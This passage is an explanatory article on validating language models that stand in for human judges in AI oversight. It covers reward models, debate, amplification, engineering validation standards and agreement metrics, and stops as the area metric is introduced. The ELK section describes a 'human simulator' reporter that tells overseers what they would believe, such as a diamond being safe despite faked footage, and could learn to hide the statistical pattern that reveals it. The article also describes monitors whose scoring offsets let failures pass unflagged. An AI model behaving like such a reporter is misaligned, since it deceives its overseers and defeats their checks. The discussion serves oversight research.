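# Validating language models that simulate human judges for AI oversight

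## Why oversight uses simulated human judges, and what validation means

A simulated judge is a language model that is meant to give the verdict a particular human evaluator, expert or group would give. The people it stands in for are called its target humans. AI developers use simulated judges when people cannot assess every output. The model may grade another model's answers during training, decide which side won an argument, or answer questions in an expert's place. Whether it agrees with its target humans closely enough to be relied on is an empirical question. Engineers who use computer simulations of airframes, reactors and medical devices have long faced a similar question, and they call the work of answering it validation.

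### Scalable oversight

Simulated judges matter most in scalable oversight, the study of methods for supervising AI systems whose outputs are too difficult or too numerous for people to judge unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two well-known definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined the problem as making effective use of a limited amount of human oversight in training, and Bowman and colleagues (2022) defined it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

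Human overseers may lack the time to check a model's work, like a programmer who understands a model's code but can read only one change in fifty. They may also lack the ability. The research agenda *Cognitive Science*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, gives the example of a rater who cannot tell from reading a piece of code whether it will run. According to the agenda, the usual strategy is to reduce a hard problem to easier ones that humans can judge reliably. An assistant model might help the rater, or two strong models might argue in front of the rater. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), the mechanism has to stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning under assessment.

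Protocols of this kind are still mostly confined to research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using one in production. Simply having a second model do the review is common, however. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) describes the typical arrangement, in which a team asks one language model whether another's output is good. It attributes this practice to the falling cost of producing text, with which human review has not kept pace.

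### Why human judgement is scarce

*AI alignment is a human problem*, a May 2026 paper from UK AISI by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, names five bottlenecks in human supervision. One is that human judgement is biased and depends on context. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal also by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists some distortions psychologists have documented. An irrelevant extra option shifts people's preference between two others. Anchoring skews numerical estimates towards a figure people happened to see first. People also stop searching once they find something good enough. These habits affect the ratings developers use to train their models.

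People also disagree about values, which differ between individuals and cultures and change over time. The question of what people would say therefore has no single answer until someone specifies which people.

Human reviewers also have limited speed and attention. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes AI agents that act faster than a person can review their work. Even with enough time, a reviewer may not stay alert. UK AISI warns that an auditor looking for rare failures in nearly flawless work will struggle to concentrate.

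The other two bottlenecks are limits on what people can work out. Counterfactual reasoning means comparing what an AI system did with what would have happened otherwise, which is hard because a supervisor sees only one course of events. Expertise-limited verification means that an evaluator must know a field to check work in it. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) gives the example of an AI system's answer to a medical question. A novice might judge the answer by its tone or length, while a clinician checks whether it triages urgency correctly and separates established protocols from contested ones.

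Throughput is the only limit of human judging that a simulated judge directly eases. A faithful simulation reproduces most of the other limits, since an accurate copy of a rater prone to anchoring will give anchored ratings. It can make scarce expertise more widely available, but an accurate copy of a clinician will miss every error the clinician would miss. Agreement with the target humans is therefore evidence that the simulated judge predicts their decisions, and it is evidence that the judge is right only to the extent that those people tend to be right.

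### Where a model takes a person's part

The most familiar place is the reward in training. In reinforcement learning, developers improve a model, called the policy, by having it produce outputs, scoring them, and adjusting it so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. A game of Go supplies its own score. Most language tasks do not, so people have to. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. The usual reward model gives each answer a number r, and puts the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at

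P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 for answer A gives about 0.88. Developers then train the policy to produce answers with a high r, using many more outputs than the raters saw.

A reward model is thus already a narrow simulated judge. It still needs many human ratings, which the review *Road of Large Language Model* describes as costly and slow to collect because the annotators must be qualified. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback replaces the annotators with an AI model. In Constitutional AI, a prominent example that Bai and colleagues introduced in 2022, the model that gives feedback follows written principles, which *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) calls a partial substitute for continuous human judgement. This change matters for validation. Developers fit a reward model to the recorded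 verdicts of actual raters, but they can use an AI grader without collecting any verdicts from the people it replaces, in which case nobody knows how well it matches those people until someone checks.

A model can also judge a debate. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum game for two AI agents and a human judge. Both agents see a question, state their answers, and then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle the last point in dispute, rather than compare every possible destination. The scheme depends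 on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an assumption to test in each setting.

They support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. Replace the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. If a single agent offers an answer x and H checks it, the method can settle questions of the form "there exists an x such that H(q, x) is true", the class NP. If two agents alternate, the form becomes

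∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …),

where one agent picks each "there exists" move and its opponent picks each "for all" move. With a polynomial number of moves, this covers PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, which theorists believe to be much larger than NP. The result concerns perfect players and an exact judge. People are neither polynomial-time programs nor exact, and Irving and colleagues offer it as an analogy only.

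Human time is also scarce in debate. Irving and colleagues therefore suggested training a model to predict the human judge's decision and letting it settle most debates. They argued that this model could be less capable than the debaters because judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. They also proposed the simplest form of validation experiment, which is to show the same debate to the person and the model and see how closely their decisions match.

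Researchers have since used both people and language models as judges in debate and in consultancy, a simpler protocol in which one model argues for an answer and responds to the judge's questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews these studies. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a single language model acts as judge, and its verdict becomes the reward label for a stronger model's answer. An experiment with a language model as judge is informative about human oversight only if people would respond to the same arguments in much the same way.

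In the most ambitious proposals, a larger system repeatedly consults an imitation of an expert. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks "beyond human scale", such as designing a transit system, where no one person can judge the result. Its method, iterated amplification, starts with a human expert H and an AI agent X. The expert breaks a question into subquestions, has X answer each one, and combines the answers. Together, H and several copies of X can answer slightly harder questions than X can alone. Developers train X to predict the combined system's answers, then the improved X helps H, and the cycle repeats.

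Doing this literally would take an enormous amount of the expert's time. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a "human predictor", H′, on records of H's decisions and used H′ to generate the training data for X. H′ must predict how H would respond to subanswers from X, and X changes throughout training, so they kept updating H′. In their experiments, H was a hand-coded algorithm working on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. They note that the experiments therefore don't show whether people can break down real tasks in the same way. The experiments also don't show how well a model would imitate a person in that role, since an algorithm is much more regular than a person.

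Christiano also described an idealised version, which Pace quotes in *Humans Consulting HCH*: a man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult a further copy, and so on. According to the explainer *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, an imitation with no abilities beyond the person's own is still useful in practice because it runs much faster and in many copies at once. Using many copies also makes inaccuracy matter more. If each copy consults five others and the chain is four levels deep, one answer depends on 5⁴ = 625 imitated answers at the bottom level alone.

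John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, discusses a bolder plan: simulate a group of alignment researchers and let them solve the problem of aligning AI. The argument in favour is that they would do no worse than the real researchers and might work faster. A true simulation would run the researchers' own minds in a stable environment, but people usually mean prompting a language model to predict, say, a post that Wentworth will write in 2050. To be useful, the post must contain ideas nobody has had yet, so the model has to generalise far beyond its training text. If it generalises too well, it may predict that an AI has taken over by 2050 and is writing under Wentworth's name. He thinks prompts about the near future are safer, and that nobody knows how wide the usable range is. One commenter suggests having the AI occasionally query the real researcher to check its predictions. That would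 help with the near future, but the argument that the copies would do no worse assumes they are accurate, and there is nothing yet to compare a post from 2050 with.

### An example: 20,000 research plans

Suppose a laboratory has an AI model that writes research plans, and 20,000 plans are waiting for review. The laboratory's experts accept or reject plans, but they have time to judge only 400, so the laboratory wants a language model to stand in for them on the other 19,600. In this example, the plan-writing model is the policy, the experts are the target humans, and the language model that accepts or rejects plans is the simulated judge.

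Research plans are hard to judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research is full of "fuzzy" tasks on which human approval does not show that the work is correct, and an expert may well accept a plan that later fails. The laboratory has no list of good plans to grade its simulated judge against. It can check whether the experts would have given the same verdicts as the simulated judge, and the 400 plans are its only direct evidence of this.

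### Verification, validation and uncertainty

Engineers have procedures for this kind of question because they increasingly replace physical tests with computation. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), which grew out of the agency's reforms after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, is meant to reduce the risk in decisions that rely on simulations. It distinguishes verification from validation, which are often treated as the same in everyday speech. Verification checks how far a simulation meets its requirements and specifications, while validation checks how closely it matches the real world, judged by the needs of its intended uses.

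The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) overview *Verification, Validation and Uncertainty Quantification (VVUQ)* defines verification as checking whether a computation fits its mathematical description. For an airflow simulation, that description is the equations of fluid motion. Nobody has equations for how an expert weighs a research plan, so verifying a simulated judge only means checking that the system runs as intended. The laboratory can confirm that it is running the model version it chose, that the model receives the whole plan, and that its software does not record "I would not accept this" as an acceptance. These checks take little effort and are worth making, but a judge can pass all of them and still disagree with the experts about every plan.

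Validation compares the simulation with what NASA calls a referent, which may be the real system, a similar system, or a more detailed simulation. In the example, the natural referent is the experts' own verdicts on the 400 plans. Verdicts from graduate students would be easier to get, but the laboratory would also have to show how closely the students resemble the experts. A second, larger language model would be even harder to justify as a referent, because its resemblance to the experts is as unproven as that of the model under test.

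NASA also distinguishes validation from calibration, which is adjusting a simulation to improve its agreement with a referent. The laboratory is calibrating if it rewrites the judge's instructions until the model matches more of the experts' verdicts. Agreement on those plans will then tend to overstate how well the model simulates the experts, and the laboratory can measure the overstatement only with expert verdicts that it didn't use for tuning.

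Any comparison also leaves some uncertainty. ASME describes uncertainty quantification as working out how variations in a simulation's numerical and physical parameters affect its results. The equivalent for a language model is varying the wording of its instructions or running it twice on the same plan. NASA divides uncertainty into aleatory, which is the variation inherent in a system, and epistemic, which comes from lack of knowledge. An expert who accepts a plan on Monday but would have rejected it on Friday adds aleatory uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty arises because the laboratory has only 400 verdicts instead of 20,000, and collecting more would reduce it.

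Under NASA's definition, validation measures how accurate a simulation is. The laboratory might learn how often its simulated judge disagrees with the experts, in which direction, and on what kinds of plan. NASA uses a separate term, accepted use, for the later finding that a simulation is sufficient for a specific proposed use. How much evidence a proposed use needs depends on the stakes, and ASME's V&V 40 standard addresses this question for medical devices. The evidence covers only inputs like those in the tests, which NASA calls the domain of validation.

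Suppose the simulated judge reliably rejects hopeless plans but is poor at telling good ones from excellent ones. The laboratory could reasonably use it to discard the worst plans, but would be unwise to let it choose the one plan to fund. Using its verdicts to reward the plan-writing model would be riskier still, because training pushes that model towards whatever the judge accepts, including plans it accepts by mistake. The judge's measured agreement with the experts is the same for all three uses. Before the laboratory can say whether that agreement is good enough, it has to write down whose verdicts it wants and what it will do with them.

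## Whose judgement is simulated, and for what purpose

The laboratory with 20,000 research plans wants "the experts' verdict" on each one. That could mean one particular expert's verdict, the spread of verdicts across all the experts, or the decision a panel of them would reach after discussion. It could also mean the verdict of an expert working with an AI assistant, or the verdict the experts would reach with unlimited time to reflect. These can differ for the same plan. Seven of ten experts might accept a plan when each reads it alone, but the same ten might reject it as a panel after one of the sceptics points out a flaw in the method.

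### A referent for each target

The laboratory would have to collect different evidence for each meaning.

| Target | Referent the laboratory could collect |
|---|---|
| One expert's verdict | That expert's verdicts, including second verdicts on some plans to show how consistent the expert is |
| The spread of verdicts in a group | Independent verdicts on the same plan from many experts |
| A panel's verdict after discussion | Decisions by panels that have met, ideally with each member's verdict beforehand |
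| An expert's verdict with AI help | Verdicts from experts using a particular assistant, with a log of what it told them |
| The verdict after long reflection | None directly; at most, verdicts after short periods of extra thought |

A model can follow a group's average closely and still miss its disagreements. *EuroExec* (2026), which compares language models with experts on European executive decision tasks, had DeepSeek v4-Pro fill in the human raters' evaluation forms. The model's scores correlated more strongly with the raters' scores than the raters' scores did with each other. The correlation was stronger because the model exaggerated the contrast between systems, overrating the best and underrating the worst, so it does not show that the model represents the average rater better than any one person could. The model also failed to capture the diversity of the raters' opinions. A laboratory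 that wants to reproduce the spread of human verdicts therefore has to compare the whole distributions of model and human scores.

Taking a vote among several language models does not simulate a panel either. Panels are useful partly because their members make different mistakes, while language models tend to make the same ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examines 92 errors that another kind of automated judge made on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. Three language models repeated the wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, against the 27.5% expected if their errors had been independent. A vote also leaves out discussion, in which panel members change each other's minds. Testing whether a simulation captures that effect requires comparing it with decisions by real panels.

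An expert's verdict with AI help depends on the assistant and on how the expert uses it. *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (2024) compares people who decided alone, people who saw an AI's explanations, and people who discussed the decision with an AI. The median decision took 23 seconds alone, 33 seconds with explanations and 236 seconds with discussion. At least a quarter of the participants who discussed the decision kept their original opinion after seeing the AI's suggestion. Verdicts from one of these arrangements are a poor standard for checking a simulation of another. If the laboratory replaces its assistant, it needs new verdicts.

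Long reflection is the hardest target, since nobody can observe what the experts would think after years of it. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports that people keep closer to a rule's wording when they have to wait before deciding whether someone broke it. Earlier research suggested that the delay gives them time to suppress an immediate moral reaction. Extra thought can therefore shift verdicts in a consistent direction, but the effect of a short delay doesn't show where years of thought would lead, or whether different people would reach the same view. The laboratory could test whether a model predicts how experts revise their verdicts after a week, but not whether it gives their fully considered view.

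What the model should predict depends on the decision. The laboratory might only need to know what most of its experts would say in order to discard hopeless plans, but it needs to know where they would disagree in order to find the plans worth discussing in a meeting.

### Should a simulation copy human mistakes?

Some uses require a simulated judge to be wrong whenever the people it simulates are wrong. If researchers want to know whether a debate format would let a dishonest debater mislead people, a simulated judge that is never fooled will make the format look safer than it is. But when the aim is to pick sound research plans, copying experts' mistakes has no value in itself, and a judge that catches a flaw the experts miss is more useful even though it simulates them less accurately.

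Agreement rates can't tell an improvement on the experts from an ordinary failure. Suppose the experts misjudge 40 of the 400 plans they have reviewed, and the laboratory tests three simulated judges:

| Simulated judge | Agrees with experts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| A: always gives the experts' verdict | 100% | 90% |
| B: always gives the correct verdict | 90% | 100% |
| C: repeats the experts' 40 mistakes and adds 40 of its own | 90% | 80% |

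The laboratory sees only the first column, so it would prefer A and have no reason to choose B over C. To measure correctness as well as fidelity, it needs some plans whose quality it can establish without the experts' verdicts.

### The human simulator problem

The same gap causes trouble when developers train an AI to tell them things they can't check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, imagine a building called the SmartVault, whose AI operates doors, traps and other machinery to protect a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show after a series of actions. Some actions could leave a fake diamond on the pedestal or make the camera show false footage. The footage would look fine to a person, but the predictor's calculations must somehow take the trick into account to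 forecast that footage.

The developers therefore train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on simple cases in which people can tell what happened, and hope that it will also answer truthfully in complicated ones. Christiano, Cotra and Xu describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator turns the predictor's information about the room into an answer. The human simulator answers with what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the actions. Both get every training question right if the human labels are correct, but if the labels contain mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it copies them. If false footage would convince a person that the diamond is safe, the human simulator reports that it is safe.

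A human simulator is an excellent simulated judge and would pass any test of agreement with the people who supplied the labels. The developers would be wrong to take passing such a test as evidence that it reports what the predictor's information implies.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical version. It uses the term "evaluation simulator", since feedback need not come from a person, and considers idealised agents that act optimally under any change in their environment. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every such agent becomes an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator is perfect during training but would make mistakes in some other situation, a training method that does not favour one equally capable agent over another may still produce an evaluation simulator. In the paper's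 example, an engineer correctly labels code as working or broken. The labels fit both "the code works" and "the engineer would say the code works", which differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. The result for perfect feedback shows that the failure is possible, but not how likely it is.

Better labels help up to a point. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a trusted person operate the SmartVault, try to fool an observer, and then supply the labels. The operator might hack the camera in a way the observer hasn't considered, so a reporter that simulates the observer would give wrong answers in training. The laboratory could similarly have a researcher write plans with hidden flaws. Comparing the simulated judge's verdicts with the experts' would measure its fidelity, and comparing them with the known flaws would measure its correctness.

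This covers only flaws that a person can devise. A reporter could check for every trick that humans understand, pass all the operator's tests, and still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows. Giving the labellers AI assistants widens the range of tricks they understand, but a reporter could still pass the tests and miss attacks outside that range.

Christiano and colleagues also looked for statistical signs of a human simulator. Suppose the SmartVault protects the diamond 1% of the time, and a harmless-looking action leads to camera tampering 49% of the time. The diamond will look safe about half the time when the AI takes that action. A person who doesn't know what the action does will consider tampering and real protection equally likely. A human simulator will therefore report each about 25% of the time, and almost never both together. A direct translator will report tampering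 49% of the time and protection 1% of the time, with no correlation. The negative correlation between the human simulator's reports would reveal it, unless the reporter also learned to adjust its answers to hide the correlation, and Christiano and colleagues sketch how it could.

Others have tried to solve the problem with a model of the human. In the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, one group of entries would compare a reporter with a second model known to predict human behaviour, and treat a close resemblance as a warning. *ELK Proposal* assumes a perfect simulation of the person who labels the data. The AI would have to do part of its thinking through that simulation, which might force it to translate its information into human terms. A commenter argued that even this would not guarantee truthful answers, because the AI could feed the simulated person footage from extra,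 imaginary cameras, and a clever enough trick would fool those cameras too.

### Interpreting mistaken feedback

Knowing how people err can also make their feedback more useful. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, start from an early experiment in which an AI learned to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. If developers take this approval at face value, they reward the AI for hovering the hand there. But if they know that the evaluators believed the hand had grasped the ball, they can count the same approval as evidence that people value grasping.

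Lang and Forré describe behaviour by its features, such as whether a piece of code has a vulnerability. The person gives each feature ω a weight R(ω), positive or negative. The true value of a behaviour ξ depends on how strongly each feature is really present, λ(ξ, ω):

G(ξ) = Σ λ(ξ, ω) · R(ω).

The person's rating of an observation o depends on how strongly they believe each feature is present, ε(o, ω):

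G_O(o) = Σ ε(o, ω) · R(ω).

Developers see the ratings and want the true values. If they know λ and ε, they can try to work out the weights from the ratings. In one example, a child called Alice rates four stories −3, 1, 0 and 4. The stories differ in how much rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral instruction they contain. Solving four equations gives these features weights of −2, 2, 1 and −1, respectively. The first story contains rule-breaking and a moral lesson, so its rating is −2 − 1 = −3.

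This fails when the ratings carry no information about some feature. In another example, an evaluator rates four pieces of code and misses a vulnerability in one of them. Since the evaluator doesn't believe any of the four has a vulnerability, the ratings would be the same whatever weight the evaluator gives to vulnerabilities. Even a scoring rule that rewards vulnerabilities would therefore fit the feedback perfectly.

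Adding a fifth piece of code, in which the evaluator does notice a vulnerability, solves the problem. Suppose the evaluator rates the first vulnerable piece 2, believing it is valid code with no vulnerability, and rates the new piece, which is valid but visibly vulnerable, −3. From the difference, the developers can infer that a vulnerability has a weight of −5. Because they also know the evaluator missed the vulnerability in the first piece, they can correct its rating from 2 to −3.

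Ambiguity remains when some change to the weights would leave every rating the same but alter the true value of some behaviour. Lang and Forré write the ambiguity as Λ(ker(E) ∩ V), where V is the set of weights that the developers consider possible, ker(E) contains the weight changes that don't affect the ratings, and Λ converts weights into true values. They call a belief model complete if this ambiguity is zero. One sufficient condition is that the evaluator's beliefs about the observations, taken together, span every combination of features that can really occur. To meet this condition, the evaluator has to notice each kind of problem at least sometimes.

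Nobody has an exact model of what an evaluator believes, so Lang and Forré introduce belief model covering. A substitute model covers the true one if, for any weights in the true model, the substitute has some weights that give the same true values and the same ratings. A substitute that uses different concepts from the evaluator's can still do this if a single linear translation turns its features into the evaluator's, both for what happened and for what the evaluator believes happened. If the substitute covers the true model and is also complete, any weights that fit the ratings will give the right values.

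A covering model is always at least as ambiguous as the true one, so a very flexible substitute can be too ambiguous to be useful. Lang and Forré illustrate this with a hand and a button on a grid of four squares. The evaluator sees the grid from below, can't tell the upper row from the lower one, and doesn't care whether the scene is mirrored. A substitute that treats mirror-image scenes as different covers the evaluator's model, but it allows a reward for pressing the button in one scene and an equal penalty in the other, which would cancel out in every rating. Requiring mirror-image scenes to have equal rewards removes the ambiguity.

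Lang and Forré suggest building such a substitute using a language model's internal activations as the features. Developers would show the model what the evaluator saw, with the instruction "Think about the following input like a typical human evaluator", and find weights that predict the evaluator's ratings from the activations. They would then run the model on the full behaviour without the instruction and apply the same weights to score what really happened.

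The idea is untested, and Lang and Forré consider matching the evaluator's beliefs its most speculative part. A model can imitate a person's answers without a corresponding change in its activations. Their theory also assumes that values are linear in the features and that the covering is exact. But if the approach worked, a faithful simulation of human mistakes would help developers correct for those mistakes. The simulation would also need a richer referent than accept-or-reject verdicts, because the laboratory would have to ask its experts what they thought each plan would do.

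### Conceptual validation

Lang and Forré's list of features and beliefs is an explicit theory of the evaluator. Most simulated judges lack one, which is a problem for the engineering approach. NASA defines conceptual validation as determining how adequately the concept or design of a simulation represents the real world for its intended uses. The concept consists of the assumptions, simplifications and descriptions behind the simulation. NASA grades validation evidence from 0 to 4, and Level 1 requires a clearly stated problem and a conceptual model that sufficiently addresses it. A simulation that doesn't meet this condition can't reach Level 1 or any higher level, however well its results match measurements.

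A simulated judge has no equations that the laboratory could examine for omissions. But a conceptual model, in NASA's sense, should be independent of any particular implementation, so the laboratory can describe how its experts judge plans before it chooses a language model. It might find that they look first for a hypothesis that an experiment could refute, that they discount plans needing equipment the laboratory lacks, and that they often know who wrote the plan.

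Such an account can expose faults in the design before anyone runs the judge. If the experts know what equipment is available and the simulated judge sees only the plan, the judge lacks information the experts use. A simulation based on the text alone may also be designed to predict the wrong judgement if the experts can question a plan's author. The laboratory can fix these faults or restrict the judge's use.

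The account doesn't show that the language model weighs the same things as the experts. The model's own explanation of a verdict may sound right but have little to do with how it reached the verdict. A better test is to draw predictions from the account and check them. If experts care about refutable hypotheses, removing the hypothesis from a good plan should make both the experts and the simulated judge more likely to reject the plan. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* describes a similar test. Since delay changes people's verdicts on rule violations, the researchers varied how much reasoning several language models could do before answering, to see whether the models' verdicts would change too.

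These tests are themselves empirical comparisons, so NASA's order can only partly be followed for language models. Engineers can assess much of a physical model's concept before they look at its results. With a language model, they can assess the question, the inputs and the intended use in advance, but most of the evidence about how it judges has to come from its behaviour.

### Verification checks

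Verification is easier to carry over and requires few new human verdicts. NASA asks users of third-party software to assess both the software and what they have built with it. For a simulated judge, the laboratory would assess both the language model and the prompts and code it wrote itself.

**Fixed versions.** The laboratory should record the exact model version, the full prompt, the settings, and the code that converts the model's text into a verdict. A model's commercial name may not identify a version, because some vendors can change which model a name refers to. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had every judge score the same 12 essays at the start, middle and end of the data collection, so that a shift in the scores would reveal an unannounced change. The check caught one vendor restricting access to a model partway through, when the model refused all 12 requests. *When the Judge Changes,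 So Does the Measurement* (2026) adds a check on the conversion code, which is to record whenever the code can't read a verdict and what it does instead, because a default value could otherwise pass for a judgement.

**Repeated runs.** Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same judge can give different verdicts on the same plan. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) separates this instability from systematic bias, sensitivity to wording and settings, and disagreement between different models. Running the judge several times and taking the majority verdict reduces only the instability. If a judge accepts a plan in 80% of runs, a single run has a 20% chance of rejecting it, and the majority of three runs has about a 10% chance. Repetition makes the judge more consistent, but not more like the experts. Random variation in one model's output also does not represent disagreement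 among people.

**Swapped order.** A judge that compares two answers may favour whichever comes first. The laboratory can present each pair in both orders and count how often the preferred answer changes. Any change is an error if the judge is supposed to assess quality, but a judge that is supposed to predict raters with an order bias should show the same bias. Only an experiment on the raters can show how large their bias is.

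The *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a set of automated tests, rewords answers, changes their formatting, and makes them longer or shorter without changing their content. The judge's score should stay about the same. Other tests reverse an answer's meaning, and then the score should change. Both kinds are necessary because a judge that accepts everything would pass every consistency test. Tests also need to reword the judge's instructions. *LLM Judges as Raters* did this by having judges score several hundred essays with a paraphrased marking guide.

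**Regression tests.** Engineers rerun old tests after changing a simulation to check for unintended effects. For a simulated judge, the laboratory would keep a fixed set of plans and compare the old and new models' scores on them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), which draws on 14,882 verdicts from language models, finds that a new version can differ in several independent ways. If it scores everything higher by a similar amount, applying one correction to all the scores is enough. If it ranks the items differently, no overall correction can restore the old results, and the laboratory has to score everything again. If it can no longer tell good items from bad, the laboratory shouldn't use it. A new version may also agree with the experts more than the old one did, but the laboratory can only establish that by comparing the new scores with the experts' verdicts.

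**Memorised data.** A language model's training text may include the experts' verdicts, particularly if they come from published reviews. The model can then repeat a verdict without assessing the plan, so its agreement with the experts is weak evidence that it would agree with them on plans it has never seen. The safest referent is a set of unpublished verdicts that the experts gave after the model's training ended. The laboratory can also test for memorisation by giving the model only a plan's title and asking for the experts' decision. If the model does much better on published plans than on comparable unpublished ones, it is probably remembering verdicts. Another test is to add a serious flaw to a well-known plan and check whether the model still gives the published verdict.

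## Measuring how far a simulated judge departs from people

Suppose the laboratory runs its simulated judge on the 400 plans its experts have already judged, and takes the majority of the experts as the human verdict on each plan. It gets these counts:

| | Experts accept | Experts reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated judge accepts | 264 | 56 | 320 |
| Simulated judge rejects | 16 | 64 | 80 |
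| Total | 280 | 120 | 400 |

A validation metric reduces a comparison like this to a number that measures how far the simulation's results are from the referent. Every such number leaves something out, possibly the error that matters most to the laboratory.

### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of plans on which the two verdicts match:

p_o = (264 + 64) / 400 = 0.82.

This figure depends heavily on how often the experts accept plans. A program that accepted every plan without reading it would match the experts on 280 of the 400 plans, or 70%.

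Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two unrelated sets of verdicts would reach by chance. The experts accept 70% of the plans and the simulated judge accepts 80%. If their verdicts had nothing to do with each other, both would accept 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of the plans and both would reject 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%, which makes the chance agreement p_e = 0.62. Kappa is the share of the remaining gap that the judge closes:

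κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.82 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) ≈ 0.53.

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and the program that accepts everything gets 0.

This judge's main fault is leniency. It accepts 56 of the 120 plans that the experts rejected (47%) but rejects only 16 of the 280 that they accepted (6%). Neither agreement nor kappa shows this, because both count the two kinds of error equally. If the 56 and the 16 were swapped in the table, both figures would stay the same, although the judge would then accept only 16 of the 80 plans that the experts rejected (20%).

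Agreement also changes with the mix of plans. If the judge keeps the same two error rates but the experts would accept 90% of the plans in a batch, agreement rises to 90%, even though the judge still accepts 47% of the plans the experts would reject. If the experts would accept half the plans, agreement falls to 74%. Kappa varies less, at 0.47 and 0.48 respectively, but it doesn't show the judge's leniency in either batch.

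If the 400 plans are a random sample of the 20,000, the laboratory can apply these rates to the 19,600 unreviewed plans. The judge would accept about 15,700 of them, including about 2,700 that the experts would have rejected. It would reject about 3,900, including nearly 800 that the experts would have accepted.

Kappa compares two sets of verdicts. For larger groups of raters, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha,

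α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha allows for missing ratings, and on a five-point scale it can count a disagreement between 1 and 5 as worse than one between 4 and 5.

### Correlation

If the experts and the simulated judge also score each plan from 0 to 100, the laboratory can measure how closely the scores rise and fall together. With s_i for the simulated score of plan i, h_i for the human score, and s̄ and h̄ for the averages, the Pearson correlation is

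r = Σ(s_i − s̄)(h_i − h̄) / √(Σ(s_i − s̄)² · Σ(h_i − h̄)²).

Pearson's correlation is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and 0 if there is no linear relation. Rank correlations use only the order of the scores. Kendall's τ, for instance, is the share of pairs of plans that the judge and the experts rank in the same order, minus the share that they rank in opposite orders.

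Correlation is useful when only the ranking matters, but it ignores any constant difference between the scores. That is a problem when somebody acts on the scores themselves. Apollo Research (2026) tests language models that monitor AI agents and score the severity of their failures from 1 to 10. Suppose a company stops an agent whenever the score reaches 7. A monitor that scores everything two points lower than people do would miss every failure that people score 7 or 8, even though its scores have a correlation of 1 with theirs.

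A high correlation can also come mostly from easy cases. If a few hundred plans are clearly bad, a judge that gives them low scores will correlate well with the experts' scores across the whole set, even if it ranks the ten best plans at random.

### Calibration of stated probabilities

A simulated judge can also state how likely the experts are to accept a plan. Its probabilities are calibrated if the experts accept about 80% of the plans that it gives an 80% chance, about 30% of those that it gives 30%, and so on. (This is a different sense of the word from NASA's.) To check this, the laboratory can group the plans by stated probability and compare the average probability in each group, p̄_b, with the share that the experts accepted, ȳ_b:

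calibration error = Σ (n_b / n) · |p̄_b − ȳ_b|,

where n_b is the number of plans in group b.

Calibration alone doesn't make a judge useful. One that gives each of the 400 plans a 70% chance has a calibration error of zero and offers no help in choosing between them. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, also takes account of how well a judge separates plans:

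B = (1/n) Σ(p_i − y_i)²,

where y_i is 1 if the experts accept plan i and 0 if they reject it. Lower is better. The judge that always states 70% scores 0.21. The simulated judge in the table scores 0.18 if the laboratory reads its verdicts as probabilities of 100% and 0%. But the experts accepted 82.5% of the plans that it accepted and 20% of those that it rejected. If it states those figures instead, its score falls to about 0.15. It separates the plans no better than before, but its stated confidence now fits its record. As with any tuning, the laboratory would need new plans to check the improvement.

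### The area metric

Engineers face a related problem when a simulation predicts a range of outcomes and they have to compare it with scattered measurements. Ferson, Oberkampf and Ginzburg, in *Validation of imprecise probability models* (2008), use the area between two curves:

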